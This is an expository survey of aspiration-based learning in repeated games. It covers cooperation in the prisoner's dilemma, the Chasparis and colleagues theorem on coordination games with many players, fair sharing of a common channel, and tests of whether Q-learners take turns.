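Cho and Matsui find that two players in a prisoner's dilemma end up cooperating if exploiting a cooperator pays only modestly more than cooperating with it, but not if it pays much more. A simplified calculation suggests why the size of the gain matters. Suppose both players aspire to more than 3 and a disappointed player switches half the time. Only a player who defects while the other cooperates is satisfied. In the long run, both players cooperate in one round out of eight, both defect in three, and only one defects in the other four. In the running game, each player then averages 1.75, so both aspirations fall below 3 and mutual cooperation becomes satisfying.

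If a lone defector earns 10 instead of 4, the average payoff at the same frequencies is 3.25, so the aspirations settle above 3 and mutual cooperation disappoints both players. (They earn slightly more than they would by always cooperating, so it is less clear that they have failed.) With a constant β, a long enough run of bad luck would eventually bring both aspirations below 3 even in this game. When β keeps shrinking, the necessary run keeps getting longer and may never occur.

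### Starting with high aspirations

Coordination should be easier when the players agree on which outcome is best. Pazgal (1997) proved that in such games of mutual interest, satisficing players reach the best outcome with probability close to one if their initial aspirations are high enough and their trembles meet certain conditions.

Suppose two players each choose between two actions. Matching on one action pays them 3 each, matching on the other pays 1 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. If both begin with aspirations of 0.5, they settle on whichever match they hit first. If they begin at 5, no outcome satisfies them, so they keep trying both actions while their aspirations fall. The good match satisfies them once their aspirations fall to 3, and the poor match only once they fall to 1. At β = 0.01, the fall from 3 to 1 takes at least 109 rounds, even if the players earn nothing, which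 is usually long enough to hit the good match. Simon's house seller similarly starts with a high price and lowers it.

Pazgal's theorem assumes trembles as well as high initial aspirations, although simulations suggest that the exact form of the trembles matters little. Kim (1999) also studied games of common interest, and Napel describes Kim's findings as similar to those of Karandikar and colleagues.

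Starting with high aspirations is less straightforward in the prisoner's dilemma, because aspirations fall below 4, the lone defector's payoff, before they fall below 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. While both players' aspirations are between 3 and 4, a lone defector is satisfied and its partner is not. The partner's aspiration can then fall much faster than the defector's, and for a while mutual cooperation would satisfy only the partner.

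Whether slow updating is best depends on the partner. In *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate*, Roy pairs an aspiration learner with a partner that maximizes its immediate payoff in a game of common interest. If the maximizer makes occasional small mistakes and the learner's aspiration adjusts fast enough, the two coordinate on the best outcome most of the time.

Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999), in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, are less optimistic about adapting aspirations in general. They asked when learning, or natural selection acting on aspiration levels, leads win-stay, lose-shift players to efficient outcomes in two-by-two games. They concluded that rules based only on a player's own payoff are not enough in a large variety of social interactions.

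Their players change action after every unsatisfactory payoff, and this lack of inertia can prevent coordination. In the matching game above, two players who have chosen different actions both earn 0. If both are certain to switch, their actions will differ in every later round too. With inertia, one of them will eventually repeat its action while the other switches. The pessimistic result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues, which doesn't apply to players without inertia.

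### Aspirations set by what others earn

People and firms often judge their results by how others are doing. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, considers an economy with very many markets, each containing two firms that always face each other. Firms that persistently earn less than average go bankrupt, get taken over or lose their managers, so Dixon assumes that in the long run every firm aspires to at least the economy's average profit. A firm that earns less than its aspiration experiments, choosing each strategy with at least some minimum probability.

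Dixon proves that the share of markets in which the firms collude approaches one under three further conditions. Two firms must be able to earn the highest possible joint profit while splitting it equally. Aspirations must not exceed each firm's half of that profit. Finally, firms must collude in a positive share of markets at some point, to give the process a starting point.

The proof starts from the fact that colluding firms always earn at least the average, so they never change what they do. Experimentation continues in markets with a disappointed firm, and some of these markets reach collusion, directly or in two steps. Since colluding firms never stop colluding, the share of markets with a disappointed firm must shrink toward zero. Eventually almost every firm earns at least the average, which is possible only if almost all of them earn the same. Since some firms already earn the collusive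 profit, almost all of them must earn it.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, two defectors earn 1 each. This is below the average whenever pairs in a positive share of markets play anything else, because a pair with one defector averages 2 and a pair of cooperators averages 3. Mutual defection therefore survives only if the entire economy starts there. Otherwise it breaks down even without trembles, because the higher payoffs in other markets make the defectors dissatisfied.

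Dixon also simulated pairs of firms choosing among 21 levels of output. Colluding firms earned 0.125 each, against about 0.111 in the Nash equilibrium. Average profit converged to 0.125, but with large drops along the way. Each time the average rose above the profit from a common pair of outputs, all the firms producing that pair started experimenting at once. Convergence was slow because two firms choosing at random picked the collusive pair only about once in 440 attempts.

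The result fails if disappointed firms always choose the best reply to their rival, because they all defect and cooperation never spreads. Even a tiny chance of trying something else restores the theorem. A large reward for lone defection is a bigger problem. When Dixon sets it at 6, with 2 for mutual cooperation, firms keep changing their strategies forever and only one market in eight cooperates at any time.

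Differences between firms can also disrupt collusion. If one firm in each market has higher costs, it earns less than average even when everyone colludes, so it keeps experimenting. Dixon can restore collusion by letting inefficient firms aspire to slightly less than the average, but some economies then settle with a mixture of colluding and competing markets. This matters a great deal for applying the theorem to real industries, where firms are rarely identical.

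In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999) also use a common aspiration, based on a population statistic such as the average payoff, but their players meet a new partner every round. Dissatisfied players switch at a rate that increases with their dissatisfaction. If they are responsive enough, a constant share of the population, always less than half, cooperates in the long run.

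The running game shows where the limit of one half comes from. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 2x. The dissatisfied players are the cooperators who met a defector, who make up x(1 − x) of the population, and the defectors who met another defector, who make up (1 − x)². An exploited cooperator falls short of the average by 1 + 2x, and a defector who met a defector by only 2x, so exploited cooperators switch faster. For the two flows to balance, there must be fewer exploited cooperators than dissatisfied defectors, which requires x to be below one half. If the switching rate is proportional to the shortfall, the balance is

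x(1 − x)(1 + 2x) = (1 − x)² × 2x,

which gives x = 1/4. The average payoff is then 1.5, half of what full cooperation would pay.

Dziubiński and Roy (2007), in *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games*, contrast their results with Dixon's and infer that full efficiency requires stable partnerships. Matsui and Cho (2008), in *Matching, Repeated Game and Aspiration*, find a compatible result in a large population whose members can decide to continue a partnership. If outside events rarely break up partnerships, almost everyone is in a lasting one at any given time and plays the efficient outcome with equal payoffs.

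In coordination games, though, random matching doesn't always prevent efficiency. In Dziubiński and Roy's own model, randomly matched players choose between an aspiration rule with a constant target and a best-reply rule that requires costly information about the population. Under some conditions, everyone ends up using the aspiration rule and playing the efficient action.

Full cooperation is possible with changing partners even in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on whom players compare themselves with. *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (Posch, 2001) includes a model in which each player, before playing, copies its new partner's last action if the partner earned more in the previous round. After the first round, two partners therefore always play the same action, so neither can exploit the other, and each earns either 3 for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection. A player who earned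 1 switches to cooperation on meeting one who earned 3. Defection survives only where two players who earned 1 meet, so a share p of defectors becomes p² in the next round. If 90% of players are defecting, only about 0.1% still defect six rounds later.

The outcome is very different if players compare themselves with a randomly chosen member of the population and then play against somebody else. Others now copy a player who earned 4 by exploiting a cooperator, and they defect against new partners. If 90% of players cooperate at first, only about 0.3% still cooperate after nine rounds, according to Posch's formula.

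Posch gets the same two results, though they take longer to emerge, when players don't copy but switch to their other action after earning less than the person they compare themselves with. Simulations show that with more than two actions, this simpler rule no longer leads everyone to a single action, although copying the more successful partner still does. Comparing with partners also sustains some cooperation when some people always defect, as long as they make up less than half of the population.

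These social rules all need more than minimal information. Dixon's firms need to know the average profit in the economy, and Palomino and Vega-Redondo's players need the population statistic that sets their common aspiration. Posch's players need to see another player's last payoff and, if they copy, its last action. A company may be able to find average profits in published accounts, but a radio transmitter may have no way of learning how well other transmitters are doing.

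The results in the table are for the prisoner's dilemma unless it names another game.

| Model | Partner | What sets the aspiration | Main conditions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karandikar and colleagues | Same | Own payoffs, constant β | Inertia; trembles become rare, then updating becomes slow | Mutual cooperation most of the time |
| Napel | Same | Own payoffs, constant β | As above | Bargaining game: efficient, but the division depends on the trembles |
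| Cho and Matsui | Same | Average of all own payoffs | Modest gain from defecting | Mutual cooperation |
| Pazgal | Same | A high starting level | Certain kinds of tremble | Games of mutual interest: best outcome with probability close to one |
| Posch and colleagues | Same | Learning or selection, using own payoffs only | No inertia | Two-by-two games: often inefficient |
| Dixon | Same | Average profit in the economy | Equal firms; some markets already collude | Nearly all markets collude |
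| Palomino and Vega-Redondo | New every round | Population statistic, such as average payoff | Players respond strongly enough | Some cooperate, always fewer than half |
| Posch, comparison with partner | New every round | New partner's last payoff | Everyone uses the rule | Everyone cooperates |
| Posch, comparison with others | New every round | Last payoff of a random player | Everyone uses the rule | Everyone defects |

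## Many players in coordination games

Karandikar and colleagues proved their theorem for two players with two actions each, but a wireless network may have dozens of nodes with several options each. A node can usually measure how well it is doing but cannot calculate its best reply to the others. Chasparis and colleagues extended the analysis to any finite number of players and actions. Their main theorem, published in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* in 2013, gives conditions under which aspiration learners spend almost all their time at outcomes that every player prefers to the rest.

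### The rule in full

Each player follows the basic aspiration rule, so after a shortfall of x it repeats its action with probability max(h, 1 − cx). With the tremble r written out, the aspiration changes according to

ρ ← ρ + β(payoff − ρ) + r.

The tremble is zero with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly from the interval between −ζ and ζ. Players tremble independently. The theorem requires the new constant, ζ, to be small. If the new aspiration would fall outside a fixed range, slightly wider than the range of payoffs, the player sets it to the nearest end of that range.

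### A broad definition of a coordination game

In everyday examples of coordination, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, players want to match each other's actions. Chasparis and colleagues use a wider definition. A game is a coordination game if we can pick out a set of target outcomes that meets three conditions:

- **Joint preference.** Every target outcome pays every player at least as much as any outcome outside the set. If it always pays strictly more, the game is a strict coordination game.
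- **Harmless improvement.** At any other outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, some player can gain by changing its action without making anyone else worse off.
- **Spreading disappointment.** At any Nash equilibrium outside the target set, the players can abandon their actions one after another in such a way that, at every step, those who have already moved and the next one to move all earn less than in the equilibrium. After all but one have moved, everybody is worse off.

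Their example is this stag hunt:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Choose B** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game meets all three conditions with (A, A) as the only target outcome. (A, A) pays both players 4, and no other outcome pays either player more than 3. When the players' actions differ, either player can switch to match the other, which benefits both. The only other Nash equilibrium is (B, B). If one player switches from B to A there, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2, so both earn less than 3.

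Many versions of the stag hunt fail the last condition when (A, A) is the target, because B gives a payoff of 3 whatever the other player does. A player who left (B, B) would hurt only itself, and its partner would stay content. Bendor and colleagues' protected equilibria, in which neither player's deviation can hurt the other, fail for the same reason.

The prisoner's dilemma used as the running example has no useful target set. Suppose the set includes the outcome in which only player 1 cooperates. Player 1 gets 0 there and more everywhere else, so the set must include every other outcome too. The same is true of the outcome in which only player 2 cooperates. If the set leaves out both of these outcomes, it must also leave out mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because both give each player less than the 4 a lone defector earns. The set must therefore contain either all four outcomes,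 which makes the theorem trivial, or none, which violates harmless improvement because a player can gain from leaving mutual cooperation only by hurting its partner.

The many-player theorem does not cover the game in which Karandikar and colleagues proved that cooperation prevails. Their players leave mutual defection because one player's attempt at cooperation gives the other a payoff of 4, which raises the other's aspiration. In the many-player proof, players leave a bad equilibrium only because they disappoint one another. If a lone defector earned 0.5 instead of 4, an attempt at cooperation would disappoint both players, and the theorem would cover the game, with mutual cooperation as the target.

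A later paper by Chasparis, *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017), defines coordination games differently, as games with positive payoffs in which a player's best response never makes anyone else worse off. The paper shows that a type of reinforcement learner ends up at Nash equilibria in such games, but these equilibria need not be efficient.

### Reducing the process to a finite chain

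The first of the theorem's two parts applies to every finite game, including the prisoner's dilemma. An aspiration can take any value in a range, so the learning process has infinitely many states. Chasparis and colleagues show that as trembles become rare, we can replace this process with a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. The chain has one state for each combination of actions, and in that state every player's aspiration equals its payoff. For two players, these states are Napel's conventions, so the prisoner's dilemma has four.

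To see why, consider the players between trembles. If they all happen to repeat their actions, each shortfall shrinks by a factor of 1 − β per round. A player who starts with a shortfall of x, small enough that h plays no role, never switches with probability

(1 − cx) × (1 − cx(1 − β)) × (1 − cx(1 − β)²) × …

This is positive because the amounts subtracted from 1 have a finite sum, cx/β. So from any state, the chance that nobody ever changes action again is at least some fixed positive number. Since the players have unlimited attempts, their actions eventually become permanent and their aspirations approach the resulting payoffs.

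When δ is tiny, the players almost always settle before the next tremble, and two players rarely tremble in the same round. The chain's probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore the probability that a single player's tremble, followed by undisturbed play, leads from s to s′. Since a series of single trembles can lead from any combination of actions to any other, the chain has a unique long-run distribution. As δ goes to zero, the share of time that the learners spend near each state approaches that state's probability in the distribution, whatever their initial actions and aspirations.

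### The mistake in the 1998 proof

Karandikar and colleagues used a similar reduction for two players in 1998, but Chasparis and colleagues point out that the earlier proof wrongly assumes the strong Feller property for rounds in which exactly one player trembles. A process has the Feller property if a small change in the current state has only a small effect on the expected value, one round later, of any continuous function of the state. The strong Feller property requires the same for every bounded measurable function, including functions that jump, so the probability of any event one round later must vary continuously with the current state.

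For example, suppose player 1 trembles while player 2 has an aspiration of 3 and receives 3. Player 2's next aspiration is then certain to be exactly 3. If its aspiration had been even slightly higher, that probability would be zero instead of one, because player 1's tremble adds no randomness to player 2's aspiration. Napel attributes the strong property only to rounds in which both players tremble, but the efficiency proof for the bargaining game still cites the 1998 result.

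The corrected proof needs only the ordinary Feller property. Chasparis and colleagues first show that, without trembles, the expected value of any continuous function of the state converges as the number of rounds grows, at a speed with a common bound for all starting states. This holds because the same minimum chance that actions become permanent applies to every starting state. Uniform convergence makes the limit continuous in the starting state, and it also means that the random waiting time until the next tremble stops mattering as δ goes to zero. Any limit of the learners' long-run distributions must then be a long-run distribution of the process that alternates one tremble with endless undisturbed play. That process has only one long-run distribution, so the learners' distributions converge to it. The conclusion of the 1998 step therefore still holds, and it now covers any number of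 players.

### Why play stays at the target outcomes

The second part of the theorem covers the case where β also goes to zero. In a strict coordination game that meets one of two further conditions, the chance that a tremble takes the chain out of the target set then vanishes, while the chance of entering the set does not.

In the stag hunt, suppose both players have settled on (B, B) with aspirations of 3, and a tremble raises player 1's aspiration to 3.05. At c = 0.2, player 1 initially has a 1% chance of trying A in each round. If β = 0.001, the excess fades so slowly that player 1 is almost certain to try A at some point. The payoffs of 0 and 2 then disappoint both players, and they change actions until they match again. They reach (A, A) before returning to (B, B) about one time in seven. They stay at (A, A) because its payoff of 4 satisfies them when their aspirations are near 3.

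Suppose the two players have settled on (A, A) and player 1's aspiration jumps from 4 to 4.05. Player 1 tries B, player 2 is disappointed, and soon both may well be choosing B. But (B, B) gives them only 3, which is below their aspirations of about 4, so they keep switching. While their aspirations are around 3.75, they play (A, A) in roughly 4% of rounds and get an average payoff of about 2.35 in the others. At β = 0.01, their aspirations take about 36 rounds to fall from 4 to 3.5, and the chance that they never play (A, A) in that time is about 20%. At β = 0.001, the fall takes about 360 rounds and the chance is about one in ten million.

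For the whole game, the proof compares how often play enters and leaves the target set. In the long run, the two rates are equal, so if trembles almost never lead out but regularly lead in, play can spend only a tiny share of its time outside. Trembles also lead in from inefficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. A tremble can prompt one player to make a harmless improvement, after which everyone is content and the total payoff is higher. The total cannot rise forever in a finite game, so a limited number of such steps leads either to the target set or to a Nash equilibrium outside it, from which the players can escape by disappointing one another.

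The further conditions prevent a situation in which one player still wants too much when the others have already come to accept a bad outcome. Let Δmin be the smallest amount that any player loses when play moves from a target outcome to one outside the set, and Δmax the largest difference between two payoffs of the same player. Let g be the largest gap between two players' payoffs in the same outcome. The theorem requires one of the following:

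- **Similar payoffs.** g is smaller than Δmin, and trembles are smaller than (Δmin − g)/2.
- **A shared best outcome.** The target set consists of exactly those outcomes that give every player its highest payoff in the game, and trembles are smaller than Δmin²/(4Δmax).

The stag hunt satisfies the condition on a shared best outcome. Its Δmin is 1 and its Δmax is 4, so trembles must be smaller than 1/16. To see why, suppose player 1's aspiration jumps to 4 + ζ. Even (A, A) then disappoints player 1 until its aspiration is back at 4. In each round at another outcome, player 1 gets at most 3, so its aspiration falls by at least β, while player 2's falls by at most 4β. By the time player 1 can accept (A, A) again, player 2's aspiration has dropped by at most about 4ζ. If ζ is below 1/16, this drop is less than 0.25, and player 2 is still far from accepting (B, B).

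When all players have similar payoffs in every round, the target outcomes may differ in whom they favour. Similar payoffs keep the players' aspirations close together. As the aspirations fall, they pass through a range in which any target outcome satisfies everyone and no other outcome satisfies anyone. Chasparis and colleagues also use the condition of similar payoffs for their theorem on equal shares of a common resource.

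The table applies these tests to games from earlier in the discussion.

| Game | Target outcomes | g | Δmin | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt above | (A, A) | 2 | 1 | Yes, shared best outcome |
| Matching pays 3 each or 1 each, a mismatch nothing | The better match | 0 | 2 | Yes, on either condition |
| Matching pays 1 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 1, a mismatch nothing | Both matches | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
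| Napel's bargaining game | All except a refused offer | 2 | 1 | No |
| Running prisoner's dilemma | No useful set | – | – | No |

The third game narrowly fails to meet the conditions, and would meet them if the lower payoff were 0.6 instead of 0.5. Napel's game misses them by more, yet Napel proved that play there also becomes efficient, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

As in the two-player theorem, δ goes to zero first and β second. Throughout, ζ stays constant and below its limit.

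Reinforcement learners without aspirations may do worse in the same stag hunt. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) discusses this game with 1 added to every payoff, which would not affect aspiration learners. The reinforcement learners make each action more likely in proportion to the payoff it brings, and existing results allow them to end up at (B, B) with positive probability. This is because A is risky, since a partner's deviation lowers a player's payoff by 4 at (A, A) but by only 1 at (B, B). Aspiration learners face the same losses, but those who have been earning 4 are dissatisfied with 3, so they keep trying other actions.

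### A network of six nodes

Chasparis and colleagues illustrate their results with a network in which each node chooses which neighbours to receive information from. A node's payoff is 1 for every other node whose information reaches it, directly or through others, minus a fixed amount for each of its own links. In the simulation, six nodes are arranged in a ring, each can link only to its two neighbours, and each link subtracts 1/8. Each node has four options (no link, either link, or both), so there are 4,096 possible networks.

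The best network is a wheel, in which information travels around the ring in one direction. Each node has one link and receives information from all five others, so its payoff is 5 − 1/8 = 4.875, the highest a node can get in any network. There are two wheels, one for each direction.

The nodes can also get stuck in worse networks. If the ring is broken at one point and information flows both ways along the remaining line, the four nodes in the middle need two links each and earn only 4.75. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a middle node that drops a link loses contact with part of the network. But an end node can replace its link with one across the gap without lowering its payoff. Its old neighbour then has one link more than it needs and can drop it, and the other middle nodes can do the same in turn until only a wheel is left.

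The simulation used β = δ = 0.001, h = 0.01, c = 0.2 and ζ = 0.01. In the run that Chasparis and colleagues present as typical, the nodes played the wheel with a frequency approaching one, and their aspirations converged to 4.875. The inverse of each node's total distance from the others, where distance is the smallest number of links that information must cross, approached 1/15. This is the value for a wheel, where the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

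This goes beyond the theorem's guarantee in two ways. First, the network game is not a strict coordination game, as the paper acknowledges. If one node in a wheel adds a needless link, the others still earn 4.875, so Δmin is zero and no tremble would be small enough for the theorem to apply. Second, trembles are not rare compared with the speed of learning. With six nodes, one of them trembles about every 167 rounds, while an aspiration takes about 693 rounds to lose half of the change caused by a tremble. The wheel's success suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact limits, although a single run with six nodes is limited evidence.

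### Speed, noise and conflicting interests

The theorem does not give the time the players need, which can grow very quickly with the number of players. One example is a ten-player stag hunt in which everyone gets 4 if all choose A and 3 if all choose B. In any mixture, those choosing A get 0 and those choosing B get 2. The theorem applies because this is a strict coordination game with a shared best outcome.

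Suppose a tremble has disrupted the good outcome and the players' aspirations are still near 4. At c = 0.2, a third of them choose A in a typical round, and all ten do so only about once in 60,000 rounds. At β = 0.001, their aspirations fall to 3 in about 470 rounds, so they will almost certainly get used to the poor outcome before they all choose A together. They would need a β of around one in a million to usually recover the good outcome, but would then take hundreds of thousands of rounds to adjust to any real change in the game. The network is easier because its nodes can improve it one at a time instead of all at once.

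Noisy measurements are a problem even for two players. Suppose both have settled on (A, A), but each measures its payoff of 4 with an error evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1. Half the measurements are below 4, and at c = 0.2 each player abandons A in about one round out of 200. Even without trembles, no combination of actions is permanent, so the reduction to a finite chain fails. Chasparis notes that aspiration-based learning had been studied with noisy payoffs only in a scheme where all players hold their actions fixed during common exploration phases, and proposes a different rule that doesn't need such phases.

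When a game has no outcome that everyone prefers, the first part of the theorem still guarantees a unique long-run pattern when trembles are rare, but it does not identify which outcomes are common. To identify them, we would have to calculate how often a tremble leads from each combination of actions to every other, which means nearly 17 million pairs for six players with four actions each. Other learning rules, with only finitely many states, reach efficient outcomes in almost all games.

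## Fair sharing of a common resource

Under the efficiency theorem, aspiration learners spend almost all their time at the target outcomes, but the theorem doesn't determine which of these they play. Which one they played didn't matter in the six-node network, because both wheels give every node the same payoff, but it matters when two radio users share a channel, since only one can transmit at a time.

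### The common-pool game

Chasparis and colleagues model this situation as a common-pool game. Each player chooses one of several levels, such as transmission powers, and higher levels deduct more from the player's payoff. The player with the highest level gets the resource. If players tie for the highest level, they collide and nobody gets it. A tie at a lower level doesn't affect who gets the resource.

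The winner earns 1 minus the cost of its level. After a collision, the players earn nothing and still bear their costs. When somebody wins, the others bear their costs but receive a bonus large enough that every player prefers any success, even a rival's, to any collision. The definition also requires the winner to earn more than the others.

In the smallest version, two users can each stay silent or transmit. Transmitting subtracts 0.1 from a user's payoff, staying silent subtracts nothing, and the bonus for the silent user is 0.6.

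| | Other stays silent | Other transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| **Transmit** | 0.9, 0.6 | −0.1, −0.1 |

Two silent users count as a collision too, because they tie for the highest level and the channel goes unused.

Every common-pool game is a strict coordination game with the successes as its target outcomes. A collision is never a Nash equilibrium, because a player who ties at a costly level can gain by backing down, and when everyone is at the lowest level, any player can gain by going higher. Neither move hurts the other players.

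### Why the shares are equal

Chasparis and colleagues prove that the share of time in which each of n players succeeds approaches 1/n, while collisions vanish. Like the efficiency theorem, this result assumes similar payoffs, meaning that the largest gap between two players' payoffs in the same outcome (g) is smaller than the smallest loss from moving from a success to a collision (Δmin). As before, trembles must be small, and δ goes to zero before β does.

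The efficiency theorem implies that collisions vanish. The equal division follows from symmetry, because the finite chain spends the same share of time in any two states that differ only by a swap of two players' actions and payoffs.

The proof uses a formula for the long-run distribution of a finite chain. To find the weight of a state s, we draw one arrow out of every other state so that following the arrows always leads to s. For each possible drawing, we multiply the transition probabilities along the arrows, and we add these products over all drawings. The weight of s is proportional to this sum. If the chain had only two states, "player 1 has the channel" and "player 2 has the channel", the weight of the first would be proportional to the probability of moving there from the second.

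Swapping the names of two players turns every drawing for s into a drawing for the swapped state. Its product stays the same because the players follow the same rule, so any sequence of play is as likely as the same sequence with the names swapped. The totals for the two states are therefore equal. Every success by player 1 corresponds to an equally likely success by player 2, so both succeed equally often, and the same holds for any other pair of players.

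### What the payoff condition rules out

In the two-user game, g is 0.3 and Δmin is 0.6, so the theorem applies if trembles are smaller than 0.15. More generally, when two silent users earn 0, the user who misses out must earn more than half as much as the one who transmits. This is a demanding requirement for a radio channel, because a user who gains nothing from other users' messages would earn 0 whether a rival got through or the channel went unused, and the game would no longer meet the definition. The model fits better if the users belong to one network and benefit from each other's traffic.

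A battle of the sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so, can just miss the theorem's condition. Suppose coordination gives one player 100 and the other 75, and failure gives both players either 50 or 25, depending on how they fail. The gap between the players is 100 − 75 = 25 and the smallest loss from failing is 75 − 50 = 25, but the theorem requires the gap to be strictly smaller than the loss. If the less favoured player got 76, the gap would be 24 and the loss 26, and the theorem would apply with trembles smaller than 1. Even with 75, the players would spend equal time at each form of coordination, because the symmetry argument doesn't use the condition, but the theorem would not rule out frequent failures.

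Chasparis and colleagues also simulated two players with four levels, which cost 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a bonus of 0.8 at every level. The largest gap between the players was 0.1 and the smallest loss from a collision was 0.6, so this game meets the condition. In the run they show, with β = δ = 0.001, h = 0.01, c = 0.05 and ζ = 0.05, each player's share of successes approached one half and the frequency of collisions approached zero.

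The players in this game had little reason to compete for the resource, though. A player who won with the highest level earned 0.7, while a rival at the lowest level earned 0.8, which violates the paper's requirement that winners earn more. The proof still applies because the game is symmetric and every success is better for both players than any collision, but the run is weak evidence about players who strongly prefer to win the resource themselves.

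### Equal shares can mean long turns

The theorem concerns long-run shares of time and doesn't require the players to alternate. They don't alternate, because once one player has the resource and both aspirations have adjusted, neither player has a reason to change until a tremble occurs.

In the simulation, one of the two players trembles about every 500 rounds. Only about a third of trembles lead to a change of action, because downward trembles have no effect and many upward ones fade before the player tries anything else. A winner therefore keeps the resource for around 1,500 rounds on average before a disturbance, and turns can last longer because some disturbances end with the same player winning again. If trembles were ten times rarer, turns would be roughly ten times longer. The theorem guarantees exactly equal shares only in the limit as δ goes to zero, and the length of the turns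 grows without bound in that same limit.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the players need. Someone with a large file to send may not mind waiting a thousand rounds for the channel, but someone on a phone call would.

### The symmetry argument for other rules

Chasparis and colleagues prove equal shares only for their own learning rule. The same idea leads to a more general result, which is an inference here and not one of their theorems. Suppose all players in a symmetric game use the same learning rule with the same settings, and the whole system, including everything the players store, has exactly one long-run distribution. If we swap the names of players 1 and 2, the system follows the same probabilities as before, so the renamed distribution is also a long-run distribution. Since there is only one, the two distributions are the same, and player 1 has the resource as often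 as player 2. This holds for any pair of players, so if a share F of rounds ends in collisions, each of the n players succeeds in a share (1 − F)/n of rounds.

This argument requires no payoff condition and no rare trembles, but it shows only that the shares are equal, not that the resource is used efficiently. Two users who each toss a coin in every round to decide whether to transmit also have equal shares, but they waste half the rounds. The argument also fails if the players' settings differ. In Napel's bargaining game, for example, a player who updated its aspiration more slowly than its partner earned more.

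*Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) uses the same reduction to a finite chain for a family of reinforcement learners without aspirations, and again finds a single long-run distribution. The argument should therefore extend to these learners.

Q-learners may qualify if they never stop exploring and keep α constant. Every sequence of actions then remains possible, so the system plausibly has only one long-run distribution. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove this for two memoryless Q-learners in games that resemble price competition. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) contains a similar result for a single learner with a small enough step size. Neither result covers the common-pool game, where ties are bad for everyone and the other players are learning too.

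Even if the shares eventually become equal, this can take a very long time. Suppose two memoryless Q-learners play the two-user game above with α = 0.2 and γ = 0, and each tries the action with the lower estimate in 5% of rounds. Player 1 currently holds the channel. Player 2's estimate is about 0.57 for staying silent and about −0.05 for transmitting, since its attempts to transmit nearly always cause a collision. For transmitting to look better, about five attempts in a row would have to fall in rounds when player 1 is silent. The chance of this is about one in three million, and player 2 attempts to transmit only once in 20 rounds, so player 1 can expect to keep the channel for tens of millions of rounds.

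If exploration fades to zero, the argument no longer applies, and player 1 can keep the channel forever, even if, before play started, both players had the same chance of getting it.

Users who can all observe a common signal can get around this. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014), agents learn separately what to do for each value of such a signal. With one channel and ten agents, each agent has a one in ten chance of winning the channel for any given value. The paper measures fairness by the Jain index, which is 1 when all agents get the same and 0.1 when one of ten gets everything. For C channels, N agents and K signal values, the index is

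CK / (CK + N − C).

With one channel and ten agents, this gives 0.1 for a single signal value and about 0.92 for a hundred. The agents' luck averages out over the signal values, even though their actions for each value no longer change.

### Do Q-learners take turns?

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested Q-learners in a related contest called the Honey-Jar Game. Two to ten players start two steps from a prize, and in each round they move or stay. A player who arrives first and alone gets 100. If several but not all players arrive together, each gets 100/n (or 100/n² in a second version). If all the players arrive together, nobody gets anything. Players who don't arrive get nothing even when somebody else succeeds, so the equal-shares theorem would not cover aspiration learners in this game.

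The Q-learners used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.999, and their exploration probability fell from 0.9 to 0.004 over the first three quarters of training. Some observed only the players' positions, while others also observed who had won the last episode. The researchers compared them with players that moved or stayed at random.

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, a second paper by the same team (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), reports that with two players, one Q-learner ended up winning every time. Fading exploration should produce this kind of lock-in. The result is consistent with the claim about permanent exploration because the two-player runs lasted only 1,000 episodes. If an episode takes two rounds, the two players together make about four exploratory choices in the last 250 episodes.

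The researchers measure turn-taking over every run of n consecutive episodes. Their main score is 1 if each player wins exactly once in every run, and it falls when players collide or the same player wins repeatedly. The payoff column in the table is for Q-learners without memory, where 1 means equal total payoffs.

| Players | Equality of payoffs, Q-learners | Turn-taking, Q-learners without memory | Turn-taking, Q-learners with memory | Turn-taking, random players |
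|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

With three or more players, the Q-learners earned nearly equal amounts but took turns less well than random players. Their turn-taking improved early in training, while they still explored a lot, then got worse as exploration faded and they increasingly arrived together and split the small rewards for a partial tie. Q-learners that used a neural network instead of a table did no better with three players.

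The learners without memory were unlikely to achieve a rotation, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that both kinds of learner could represent one. Every episode starts from the same positions, so players who see only positions will repeat the same episode forever once they have stopped learning and exploring. The learners with memory therefore provide the fairer test, and they also did worse than chance.

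Aspiration learners that matched the equal-shares theorem perfectly would also fail this test. With two players, a pair of episodes scores 1 if each player wins once and 1/4 if the same player wins both. Players who take very long turns therefore score about 0.25, compared with 0.49 for random players and 0.32 for the Q-learners. With n players, the score for long turns is about 1/n². The Q-learners' low scores are thus not evidence that aspiration learners would rotate better.

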